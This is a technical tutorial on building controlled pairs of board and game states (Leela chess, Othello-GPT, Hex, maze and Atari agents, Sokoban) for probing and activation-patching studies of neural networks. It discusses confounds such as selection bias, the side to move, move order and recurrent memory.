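Selection can also change the mix of positions. In the original Lichess puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square 47% of the time, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In the filtered set the share is 83%, probably because sacrifices are hard for weak networks. Jenner and colleagues report results for the two groups separately, and the effects are generally much weaker where the squares differ. The average of 1.88 is therefore mostly an average over sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the filtered set would not support that claim.

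A researcher building a probe set can avoid most of this by using only the rules of chess to choose pairs. She can still record the network's preferred move on both boards in each pair and report the probe's accuracy separately for pairs where the move changes and pairs where it doesn't. If the probe does well only when the move changes, it may be detecting the chosen move, or the network may represent the pin only when the pin affects its choice.

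### The earlier boards

The original Leela network takes in the past eight board states, which may help it work out what the opponent's last move threatens. An edited board contradicts the boards before it, much as the closed door in the grid world contradicted the agent's memory of an open one.

Jenner and colleagues tried filling the slots for earlier boards with zeros, with copies of the current board, and with a made-up history that was legal but meaningless. Leela's output was usually about the same with all three, but in some positions it changed a lot, and they couldn't tell why. Those positions would have confounded the patching results, since a difference between two runs might have come from the history and not from the edit.

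They solved this by training Leela further until it behaved the same with or without past boards. They then ran every experiment on this fine-tuned network without giving it any history. It solved the puzzles as well as the original, and the two were equally strong when they played each other. Some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, in this case squares) also seemed to do the same job as before, though Jenner and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

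Results from the fine-tuned network, however, describe a slightly different network from the original. Even if the two play equally well, their internals may differ, and a probe fitted to the fine-tuned version may not transfer to the original. The researcher can test this by running both networks on unedited positions, with real histories for the original, and comparing the probe's accuracy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later paper in the debate over how far look-ahead determines Leela's play, kept the original network and its history for experiments that push the activations in a chosen direction. Such experiments can use ordinary game positions, so they avoid the problem of an inconsistent history.

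### Playing a different move

Another way to keep the history consistent is to reach both boards by legal moves from the same position. For example, if it were Black's turn in position 2, with the rook on d8, moving the rook to e8 would give position 1, and moving it to c8 would give position 3. Both boards have White to move and the same past, so the original Leela could receive its full input for each. The method doesn't work for every pair. Position 4 can't share a recent past with position 1, because no sequence of moves takes a pawn from a7 to e6.

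Giving both players the same number of turns keeps the same side to move on both boards in a pair. This matters because Leela's input labels pieces as the current player's or the opponent's and rotates the board so that the current player's side is always in the same place. If one board had White to move and the other Black, nearly every piece would change its place and its label in the input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, uses such pairs. It pairs a position with the one reached by a single random legal move, and keeps the pair if the text notations for the pieces are at least 90% similar but an engine's evaluations differ widely. These pairs suit a test of whether similar notation misleads a language model, but they would be a poor choice for probing Leela because the side to move differs in every pair.

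In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why one move is better than another by writing a small program that returns "true" on boards reached after the good move and "false" on boards reached after a worse one. As with probes, the difficulty is that many irrelevant properties also separate the two sets. In one of their examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates them perfectly.

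They therefore added what they call *nearby negatives*. The engine Stockfish plays on from the good move for a while, and then the player with the advantage makes a weaker move. Stockfish plays the best reply, and the resulting board enters the set if the advantage has gone and no captures or checks are pending. These boards have the same player to move as the others and the same early moves as the good continuation. In the example, Black still has a pawn on d6, so the program wrongly returns "true".

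A program's score was its lowest accuracy across the good boards, the ordinary negatives and the nearby negatives, none of which the language model had seen. When Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for programs, the average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. One program checked only that each side had a queen and at least one rook. It fitted the examples the language model had received but also accepted every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

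Their method selects boards with a separate engine, which avoids the bias of selecting them by the output of the network under study. But the boards differ by at least a move and a reply, often involving several pieces, and they are chosen to differ in which side stands better. To study a narrower variable such as a pin, the researcher would have to search the legal continuations for two that differ in the pin and little else.

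### Editing a position with two good moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, adapted the Leela procedure to test whether the network considers two lines of play at once. He used the fine-tuned network without history and looked for positions in which Leela favored two first moves about equally.

The hard part was finding positions where the two lines could be told apart. Each first move needed a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in its line needed at least 70% once the earlier ones had been played. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's recorded solution. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, because one could learn nothing about either line from patching a square they shared. Cruz also kept the requirement that puzzles be hard for a weak network. He excluded solutions that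 ended in checkmate because he had found that Leela's attention heads respond differently when mate is near. These conditions reduced 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles to 609.

The edits needed a stricter test as well. An edit that ruined only one of the lines would push Leela towards the other for an obvious reason. Cruz therefore applied the filters to both lines: after the edit, both first moves had to remain legal and both had to become much less attractive. (In the original procedure, the filter on the weak network already removes edits that make the best move illegal, because the weak network's probability for it would fall to zero.)

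Patching the square where one line's third move lands often raised the odds of the *other* line's first move. We would expect this if Leela evaluates each first move partly by what it leads to, since disrupting the follow-up would then make that line less attractive. The evidence is thin, however, because the four groups of puzzles for which Cruz plots the effect contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each, and he observes that one first move was noticeably more probable than the other in roughly half to two-thirds of the puzzles.

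Cruz also wanted positions in which two different first moves both led to checkmate on the next turn. He found none among the four million puzzles, so he built some by hand. Leela didn't always choose a mating move in them, even when the position was simple, and he suggests that such positions may have been rare in its training data. Their absence from the database is weak evidence for that, because Lichess selects puzzles with a single winning first move, and ordinary games would be a better place to check. Still, Leela's mistakes suggest that when a probe fails on a hand-built board, the network may be processing an unfamiliar position badly.

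The released code is the better source of thresholds for anyone rebuilding these datasets, because the written descriptions differ. For the 22,500 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues give limits of 10% for the weak network's probability of the solver's moves and 50% for the opponent's reply, while Cruz gives 5% and 70%.

### Building boards from a template

A researcher can also build boards from scratch instead of editing positions from games. In the Hex study, Lovering and colleagues began with a template for each of nine patterns, such as the bridge. Their program made boards with the pattern by placing the template somewhere on an empty 9×9 board and adding enemy pieces at random. For boards without the pattern, it made the same kind of board but scattered the template's pieces to random cells. They used about 2,000 of each pattern's 2,500 boards to train the probe and the rest to test it.

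This gives exact labels and as many boards as the researcher wants, and no network's output affects which boards are selected. Scattering also keeps the number of pieces the same, so a probe can't succeed by counting them. But the boards are not minimal pairs, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these boards may not occur when the agent plays against itself.

The researchers added a control to find out how much the probe could learn from the raw boards. They rearranged the cells of every board using the same random permutation, so a piece on a given cell always moved to the same new cell. The rearranged boards contain the same information as the originals, but neighboring cells are no longer neighbors and the patterns mean nothing in Hex. The researchers ran these boards through the network and trained a second probe on the activations. The first probe's accuracy minus the second's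 is called *selectivity*.

A linear probe on the input itself has zero selectivity. Relabeling the cells only reorders the probe's inputs, so reordering its weights to match gives exactly the same performance. If selectivity is above zero in a later layer, the network has used the real layout of the board in a way that makes the pattern easier to read.

Probes easily detected both kinds of ladder (a sequence of forced moves along an edge), but they did nearly as well on the control's relabeled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladder templates fit in few places because they lie along the edge, so a probe could recognize them by memorizing a small number of cells.

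Even with the control, scattering leaves a more basic difference between the boards, because the two pieces of a bridge are always close together and scattered pieces usually aren't. A probe could therefore separate many of the boards even if the network represented only how tightly a player's pieces cluster. The probe would also appear selective, because relabeling the cells destroys clusters along with bridges. A bridge also needs two empty linking cells between its pieces, which scattered pieces normally lack. In one version of each pattern, the program also connected the template to the edges of the board, so the player was about to win, and scattering the pieces could change that too.

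A more closely matched negative example would leave the player's pieces where they are. In Hex, black pieces on d4 and e5 form a bridge because both touch the empty cells d5 and e4. Moving one of White's randomly placed pieces onto d5 breaks the bridge, because White can now cut the connection by playing on e4. The number of pieces on the board and the distance between the black pieces stay the same.

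The probe might then learn to detect a white piece next to a black one, so the researcher also needs a placebo edit that moves the same white piece to c5. There it touches the piece on d4 but leaves both linking cells empty, so the bridge survives. Breaking the bridge still unavoidably worsens Black's position and gives White a useful move on e4. But a probe that only measures how close Black's pieces are to each other gives the same output on all three boards, so it fails on every bridge pair.

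## Editing a board that the model knows only through the moves

Othello-GPT receives a list of moves rather than a board, so a researcher can't flip a disc in its input the way she could move a rook in the input of a chess network that receives the board. To give Othello-GPT the same position with the disc on d4 flipped, she has to find another legal game that leads there, and that game will differ from the original in at least one move.

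In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move is one input token, and there are 60 possible tokens, one for every square except the four that are filled at the start of the game. The network's first choice for the next move is illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

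Chess models can learn from move lists too. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. A linear probe on its activations correctly identified the contents of 99.2% of squares over 10,000 games. But an average over squares can overstate how well a probe works, because many squares are easy. In Othello, for example, a disc never leaves its square, so the move list shows directly which squares are filled. Color is harder, since a disc can change color many times. The most useful Othello pairs therefore have the same squares filled and differ only in the color of one disc.

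### Whose disc, and whose turn

Li and colleagues labeled each square black, white or empty, and needed a nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, to bring the error down to 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues discovered that a linear probe is enough if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. They also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. Karvonen's chess network also represents pieces as "mine" or "yours".

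This restricts which games can form a pair. Suppose d4 holds a white disc and it is Black's turn, so the disc is "yours". If Black makes a move that doesn't flip d4, the disc is still white but becomes "mine", as does every other white disc that Black doesn't flip. If the two games in a pair had different players to move, the network's representations of them would therefore differ in nearly every filled square.

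The program should replay the game and record the player to move, or leave out games with passes. Black moves first, so the length of the move list is enough to work out whose turn it is until a player passes. After that it is unreliable, because Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no token for passing.

### Two games that differ at d4

In the usual Othello notation, columns run from a to h and rows from 1 at the top to 8 at the bottom. White starts on d4 and e5, Black on e4 and d5, and Black moves first. A legal move traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same color, and the player then flips all the trapped discs.

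Here are two games with the same four moves in a different order:

| Player | First game | Discs turned over | Second game | Discs turned over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | d3 | d4 | d3 | d4 |
| White | c3 | d4 | e3 | e4 |
| Black | f5 | e5 | f5 | e4, e5 |
| White | e3 | d3 | c3 | d3 |

In the first game, White plays c3 while e5 is still white, which traps the black disc on d4 and turns it over. In the second game, Black's move to f5 turns e5 black before White plays c3. The diagonal then has no white disc at its far end, so d4 stays black.

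Both boards end up with white discs on c3, d3 and e3 and black discs on e4, d5, e5 and f5. They differ only at d4, which is white in the first game and black in the second. It is Black's turn in both, so the d4 disc is "yours" in the first and "mine" in the second.

Black has five legal replies in each position, and four of them (b2, c2, d2 and e2) are the same. The fifth is c4 in the first game, where it traps d4 against e4, and f2 in the second, where it traps e3 against d4. This difference in legal replies is unavoidable, as is the difference in the number of discs each side has. White's last move turned over the same disc in both games, which helps because Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs have just turned over.

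Anyone running these games should first check the coordinates. Li and colleagues put the row letter before the column number and list the four opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which fits a mirror image of the board used here. In their coordinates, the first game becomes C5 C6 E3 C4. Other code may start from the unmirrored board, so it's safest to replay the converted games with the program that generated the training data.

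### Removing the last token and the order of moves

The two lists end with different tokens, e3 and c3. If the probe reads the activations at the last token, it could learn to predict "yours" whenever the last move is e3, without using the board.

Adding Black's move e2 to both games fixes this. The move turns over only e3 in each game, so d4 is still the only difference. But White now has seven legal replies if d4 is white and only five if it is black, because f2 and f4 are legal only when d4 is white. The two four-move games have the same number of legal replies, and the two five-move games end in the same token, so it makes sense to use both pairs.

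The order of c3 and e3 is harder to get rid of, because it is what makes the boards different. A probe could read which of the two came first. Breaking that link takes more games:

| Moves | c3 or e3 first | d4 | For the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 c3 f5 e3 e2 | c3 | white | mine |
| d3 e3 f5 c3 e2 | e3 | black | yours |
| d3 c3 f5 e3 b2 | c3 | black | yours |
| d3 e3 f5 c3 b2 | e3 | black | yours |
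| d3 c3 f5 e3 b2 d6 e2 f1 | c3 | white | yours |
| d3 e3 f5 c3 b2 d6 e2 f1 | e3 | white | yours |
| d3 c3 f5 e3 e2 d6 b2 f1 | c3 | black | mine |
| d3 e3 f5 c3 e2 d6 b2 f1 | e3 | black | mine |

The third and fourth games have b2 in place of e2. In the third, b2 traps both c3 and d4. In the fourth, d4 is already black, so b2 traps only c3. The two boards are identical even though c3 and e3 were played in a different order, so a probe that reads the order gives different answers for the same board.

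The last four games contain the same eight moves, and their boards differ only at d4. The color of d4 depends on whether Black plays b2 before or after e2. If b2 comes first, White recaptures d4 by playing d6, and it stays white. If b2 comes second, Black captures d4 after White has played d6, and White's last move doesn't recapture it. Each order of c3 and e3 occurs with both colors, so a probe that reads only that order scores 50% on these four games.

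The order of b2 and e2 now predicts the answer in the last four games. A linear rule could add one point if c3 came before e3 and subtract one if it came after, then add two if e2 came before b2 and subtract two if it came after. Answering "mine" for a positive total is correct in the first two games and the last four. It fails in the third, where Black never plays e2 and the total is +1, but a rule with another term or two could handle that game too. For any handful of games, some rule about the order of moves will give the right answers, so the researcher needs many different swaps, including some that occur only in the test set.

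She can also fit the same kind of linear classifier to the move list itself, with one input for each combination of a move and its place in the list. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) includes this comparison in its definition, which counts a world model as learned only if no equally simple function of the input would give the same result. If the classifier on the move list does as well on the held-out swaps as the probe does, the pairs haven't shown that the network computed anything.

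### Different moves, same board

The b2 games are a useful control because they reach the same state through different histories. A shorter pair is d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3. In both games, the first move turns d4 black, c3 turns it white, and the third move turns it black again. Both end with white discs on c3 and e5, black discs on c4, d3, d4, e4 and d5, and White to move. If White then plays e3 in both, the games also have the same last token.

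A probe for the board should give the same answers on all 64 squares for both members of a pair that reaches the same board through different moves. If it doesn't, the probe may be reading the history, or the network itself may treat the two histories differently. The network's predictions help to distinguish these explanations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests whether models accept the same continuations after different move lists that lead to the same state. A model trained on random Othello games scored 0.98 out of 1 on this test, and one trained on tournament games scored 0.00. Yet Li and colleagues also trained a network on tournament games, and its top prediction was legal about 95% of the time. So a network can play legally most of the time without treating identical boards alike, and if a probe gives different answers for the same board in such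 a network, those answers might accurately reflect the network's internal state.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a chess preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes a similar comparison inside the network. It uses a 12-layer model trained on the moves of 94 million games. The study selected boards that at least ten of 200,000 move lists reached, and measured how closely the activation vectors for the same board aligned in direction. These vectors were more closely aligned than vectors from the general population in every layer. The gap was about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest.

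The study concludes that the network represents a board the same way whichever moves led to it, so one edit should work whenever that board occurs. But two move lists that lead to the same chess board usually share most of their moves, which might be why their activations are similar. A stricter baseline would use lists that share their moves and last token but lead to different boards, as the first two games in the table do. If the two b2 games had more similar activations than the two e2 games, shared moves couldn't explain the greater similarity.

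Chess also has state that the arrangement of pieces doesn't show. Suppose both players bring out their kingside knights, move their kingside rooks one square over, and move them back. In another game of the same length, both players bring out the same knights, retreat them, and bring them out again. The pieces end up on the same squares with the same player to move, but in the first game both players have lost the right to castle kingside. The chess study grouped move lists by the arrangement of pieces, which would count these as the same board. For a same-state control, the program also has to compare castling rights and available *en passant* captures. The two games are a natural starting pair for a researcher who wants to probe for castling rights.

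### Searching for pairs

Both kinds of pair come out of one search:

1. Collect legal games and cut them off at the chosen number of moves.
2. Replay each one and record the board, the player to move, the legal replies and the discs that the last move turned over.
3. Group the games that have the same length, last token and player to move, and in which each player made the same set of moves.
4. Compare the boards within each group. Identical boards make a same-board control, and boards that differ in one square make a state pair.
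5. Record which moves changed places in each pair, and choose pairs so that no single order predicts the label.

The strict grouping misses the three-move control above, because its last tokens differ, but finds it once White has played e3.

Game records contain many pairs of short sequences with the same moves in a different order. There are only 1,396 legal ways to play the first five moves of Othello, so each occurs about 14,000 times on average in 20 million random games, and the network could have memorized what follows them. Pairs from later in the game avoid that problem, but two random games of 30 moves almost never contain the same moves in a different order. It's more practical to take one game, swap two moves by the same player, and replay it. If every move is still legal, the program keeps the result and compares the boards. A swapped game is as ordinary as any other if the network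 was trained on random games, but it may be unusual if the network was trained on tournament games.

Nanda and colleagues used a looser version of this method to study how the network detects empty squares. They took 4,569 partial games containing a chosen move, such as A4, and replaced that move with another while keeping the game legal. They then measured how much each attention head in the first layer changed the probe's estimate that the square was empty. These pairs are suitable for studying empty squares, but they wouldn't distinguish a probe for color from one that reads the list of moves, because replacing a move changes which squares are filled.

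In chess, playing the same moves in a different order usually leads to the same board, because pieces don't change color when others move past them. Swapping moves therefore produces mostly same-board controls, and a pair with different boards normally needs at least one different move. In the 2026 chess model, a move is usually two tokens, a starting square and a destination. The study fits separate probes for White's starting square, White's destination, and so on, so both sequences in a pair should stop at the same point within a move.

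### Editing the activations instead

Li and colleagues change a single disc without looking for another game. They keep the move list the same and edit the network's activations until their probe decodes a different disc on one square. The network then finishes its computation, and they check whether the moves it predicts are legal on the altered board.

Their procedure starts with the activation x at the last move. The probe gives probabilities for the state of each square, and a loss L measures how far these are from the altered board. They repeatedly make the change

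x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step and ∂L/∂x is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Changing one layer isn't enough, because later layers still receive information about the original board from earlier moves. In one of their examples, the layer after the edit restored the original disc. They therefore repeat the edit in every layer from a chosen one onwards.

An edit's score is the number of errors in the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counts as one error, so a perfect edit scores zero. In the four-move pair, the network has processed the first game and the researcher edits d4 from white to black. This should make c4 illegal and f2 legal, while b2, c2, d2 and e2 stay legal. If the edit does nothing, the network wrongly includes c4 and leaves out f2, for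 two errors.

| Edit | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's color | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases of each kind. The second set is more striking because no legal game leads to those boards, so no search through legal games could have found them. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with a single addition. To turn a disc into "mine", they added the linear probe's "mine" vector for that square, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the activations in every layer. This worked about as well as the more complicated method.

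These edits can't replace real pairs for testing a probe. The researcher uses the probe to choose the edit, so the probe's output will include the new disc whether or not it reflected the board before the edit. She does learn whether the network's predictions change to match, which bears on the separate question of whether the network uses the information. The move list also still describes the original game, much as the agent in the grid world still remembered an open door.

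Pairs of real games can make the edits more informative. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) took a partial game with two possible next moves, ran the network on both, and edited the activations for the second move to represent the board after the first. They compared the edited predictions with those from the run on the first move, averaging over 50 games. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probe was nearly at its most accurate there. A researcher can make the same comparison for a single disc with the d4 games, by editing d4 to white in the second game and checking how closely the predictions match those from the first.

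### What later edits add

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, repeated the Othello edits with a probe that combines separate vectors for squares and colors. On 1,000 held-out cases, edits with either this probe or the ordinary linear one brought the errors close to zero, even when several edits were made at once. The strength of the edit varied by case, because they tried every combination of values from 0.25 to 2.5 on each case. The result shows that some strength nearly always works, but not that a single setting works for all cases.

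They also screened the altered boards and rejected any with discs cut off from the rest. A board can pass this test and still be unreachable. For instance, if Black opens at d3 and d4 is then turned white, the discs are all still connected, but three are black and two are white. No game reaches that board, because every opening move leaves four black discs and one white one. Anyone who needs a reachable board has to find a game that leads to it.

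A successful edit is also weak evidence that the probe's vector points in exactly the right direction. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. One pair was standard Othello and a variant in which captured discs disappear instead of turning over. The probe vectors for the two games were only moderately similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet vectors from the standard game changed the predictions in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own. Edits evidently can work even when their direction is considerably off, at least when they cover all eight layers.

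MetaOthello also suggests a control for probes. In another variant, a move flips only the two end discs of a captured line, so the same moves can produce a different board. A researcher could fit a probe for the variant's board on a network trained only on the standard game. Standard training doesn't require the network to compute the variant's board where the two differ, so success there would suggest that the probe itself is computing it from information about the moves in the network's activations.

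Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoid probes, partly because probes can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that a linear map could align one model's representations closely with another's. This makes it less likely that the findings are peculiar to one network. But all seven models learned from the same move lists and could all have learned to represent the order of the moves, so the alignment can't replace the d4 pairs as a test of whether a model represents the board.

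The 2026 chess study tested edits on a larger scale, with about 498,000 interventions using linear probes. Each was meant to remove the piece that the network was about to move. After these edits, an average of 88.8% of the network's probability fell on moves that were legal without that piece. Random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time.

The study compares these with edits based on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 12,288 features, for activations with 768 entries). Those edits were barely better than no edit, scoring 41% when the unedited network scores 41.0% against the altered board. The unedited network scores this high because it gives about 60% of its probability to moving the piece in question and most of the rest to moves that are still legal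 without that piece.

The 88% score also has a weakness, because an edit could raise it just by making the network less likely to choose that square, without removing the piece from its representation of the board. The Othello test is harder to pass this way, because changing a disc often makes new moves legal and the network has to predict those too. If the edits only suppressed the choice of a square, they should work best near the output. They worked best in layers 3 to 7 and got worse after that, which is some evidence against this simpler explanation. Removing pieces that block others and checking whether the newly possible moves gain probability could settle the matter.

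## Editing simulated worlds for agents that see images or carry memory

Mazes, Atari-style games and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) run in simulators whose state a program can save, change and restore. A researcher who wants the same maze without one of its walls can delete the wall instead of searching for another legal history, as she did with Othello. But the agent receives a picture of the state, often along with older pictures or its own memory, and these may contradict the edit.

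The basic procedure is short:

1. Run the agent to the chosen step and save everything: the simulator's state, the random number generator, any stored frames and the agent's memory.
2. Restore a copy, change one field, and recompute whatever follows from it.
3. Redraw the observation with the simulator's own drawing code.
4. Compare the two images pixel by pixel. They should differ only where the edited object is or was.
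5. Run the network once on each image, starting from the same saved memory, and record the activations before either agent acts.

It's worth going through these steps once without changing anything. If the images or activations still differ, the program has failed to save something.

The image comparison can catch side effects, such as a score display that changes because removing an enemy awards points. It can also reveal that an edit barely changes the image the agent receives. The maze network described below receives a 64×64 image of a 25×25 grid, so each tile is two or three pixels wide. Off-screen differences don't appear in the images, so the program should compare the saved states too.

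### A maze with and without cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studies a network trained to move through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, keeping the agent at its starting square, and subtracted the activations without the cheese from those with it to get a "cheese vector". In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Adding the vector had no such effect.

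A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. The vector therefore seems to represent cheese in a particular place, and a probe fitted to pairs that always have the cheese in one place might fail when the cheese is elsewhere.

These pairs have a drawback for probing. Every training maze contained cheese, and the episode ended when the agent reached it, so the network was never trained on a maze without cheese. Moving the cheese instead of removing it avoids this problem. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. A program can easily find two squares for the cheese that are the same number of steps from the agent and require the same first move.

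The two squares should also be the same straight-line distance from the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese in each of about 5,000 mazes. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach it. Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. That distance hardly matters for playing well, so a researcher who listed only what matters to the task would miss it.

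Mini and colleagues also compared mazes that had different walls but the cheese in the same place. They had picked out eleven channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, that seemed to track the cheese, and they copied these activations from the network's run on one maze into its run on another. The network's most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the two mazes had the cheese in different places. It still changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels appear to carry some information about other features of the maze.

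They made their second vector, for attraction to the corner, by opening a path to the extreme top right of the maze. But the printed formula also removes the cheese from one of the two mazes, and the appendix describes the subtraction in the opposite order. Anyone rebuilding the vector should check the code and change only the walls.

### Editing the game instead of the pixels

Painting over the cheese in the image would be easier than editing the state, but it might produce a picture that the simulator would never draw. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) raises this objection to saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. These maps are usually made by blurring or masking parts of the image. To test explanations based on them, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games with editable state, and let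 the game draw each changed state.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at these gaps. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, and the highlight weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The highlight depended on the gap's location, so a probe dataset for gaps needs pairs with the gap in many places.

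They also edited the score display in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. In different versions, they reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Over 50 runs of each version, the agent did worse to varying degrees, typically because it died early. An on-screen score can evidently affect how an agent plays, so it belongs on the list of properties to hold fixed.

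A third experiment tested whether enemies became more salient as they approached the player. For one of the five enemies, distance and saliency had a weak but statistically clear correlation of −0.275 in ordinary play. When Atrey and colleagues edited the enemies' positions, the correlation fell to −0.028. They conclude that distance has little or no causal effect on saliency. But the estimated slopes for that enemy were similar (−0.008 and −0.011), so the correlation may have fallen only because the edited data were noisier.

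Atrey and colleagues call an edit *fat-hand* if it unintentionally changes something else that matters, and give teleporting the player as an example. Some of these changes follow from the rules, but others come from how the simulator works.

### Random numbers

Suppose a level generator places a guard, a coin and a key, in that order, and draws each one's column from a single stream of random numbers that begins 4, 7, 2, 6. The researcher adds a second guard between the first guard and the coin in that order.

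| Level | Guard | Second guard | Coin | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | none | 7 | 2 |
| Guard added, one stream | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Guard added, separate streams | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

With a single random number stream, the new guard uses up the number meant for the coin, and every object placed after it moves. Over many levels the coin's new column is unrelated to the label, so it can't help a probe predict the label. But the two levels are no longer a minimal pair, and activation patching between them would mix the effects of the guard, the coin and the key.

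To fix this, the researcher can give each object its own random number stream, seeded from the level's seed and the object's name. If the level already exists, the researcher can add the guard to it without drawing any random numbers.

The same thing can happen during play if several guards draw their moves from a shared stream. Even with separate streams, a guard that draws a number only at junctions can get different numbers at the same time step if an edit changes its route. The safest method is to compute each random number from the seed, the object's name and the time step, so that earlier draws don't affect it. If the agent chooses its actions at random, those draws need a separate stream too. Atrey and colleagues used two deterministic games, which largely avoids the problem.

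### Stacked frames

Agents for Atari games often receive the last few frames together, because a single frame doesn't reveal which way things are moving. If the researcher redraws only the newest frame, the older ones still show the world before the edit.

Suppose an enemy's horizontal position in the last four frames is 40, 42, 44 and 46, and a researcher wants to move it 30 pixels to the right. If she changes only the newest frame, the positions become 40, 42, 44 and 76, and the enemy appears to jump 32 pixels. A probe could learn to detect the jump. If she moves the enemy in all four saved states and redraws each frame, the positions become 70, 72, 74 and 76, and its speed stays the same.

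If the moved object could touch something, it's better to edit the oldest frame in the stack and rerun the simulator with the same actions, so that it computes any collisions. The image comparison then has to cover the whole stack. Atrey and colleagues moved enemies at every time step, so if their agents received stacked frames, apparent jumps between frames may have contributed to the noise in their data.

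### What a recurrent agent remembers

A recurrent network carries a vector from one step to the next and updates it after each observation. The researcher can't edit this memory the way she can edit a frame, because she doesn't know which numbers represent what.

Suppose a recurrent agent has had a door in view for four steps, and a researcher wants to compare its activations at the fifth with and without an edit to the door. One method is to edit the door before the episode starts and replay the same actions. The agent's memory is then consistent with the current image, but all five images differ between the two runs. The agent might also have chosen different actions in the edited world, so it's useful to check whether it would have.

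Alternatively, she can edit the door just before the fifth observation. The two runs then have identical memories up to that point, but in the edited run the new image contradicts the memory.

Her third option is to change the door in every saved state, redraw all five images, and feed them to the network from a blank memory. If the door never affected what happened, this gives the same images as a replay. If the agent walked through the doorway, a replay leaves it stuck in front of the closed door, while the redrawn images show it walking through the door. The transition check that Cano Córdoba uses would reject that history. Redrawing is mainly useful when she has the saved states but can't rerun the simulator.

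An edit may make a replayed action impossible without causing an error. Many simulators accept the command "right" when there is a wall in the way and leave the agent where it was. The remaining actions still run, but the agent is in the wrong place from that step onwards. At every step, the program should compare the agent's position, and anything it has pushed or picked up, with the original episode, and use only the part before the first unintended difference. It also has to stop if the edit ends the episode early, for instance because an enemy now catches the agent.

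Combining early and late edits gives four runs:

| Run | Door in observations 1–4 | Door in observation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | open | open |
| Always closed | closed | closed |
| Closed late | open | closed |
| Opened late | closed | open |

The always-closed and closed-late runs have the same current state and the same fifth image but different memories. They therefore serve as a same-state control, like the Othello games that reach the same board by different moves.

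A late edit does not change the activations if the door is out of view at the fifth step, so the researcher has to make the edit while the agent can still see the door.

A researcher should restore the agent's memory along with the simulator before each new edit. Atrey and colleagues tested only agents without recurrent memory, and warned that repeated edits would work badly on recurrent agents, which can memorize.

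### Walls that appear and disappear in Sokoban

A recurrent Sokoban agent shows why the timing of an edit matters. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent whose network has three recurrent layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board and updates them three times per step.

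For each square, one linear probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". Another predicted which way the agent itself would next move onto it. These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the program can't compute them from the environment state alone. For an edited level, the program can save the simulator state and the agent's memory, let the agent play to the end to get the labels, and then restore both.

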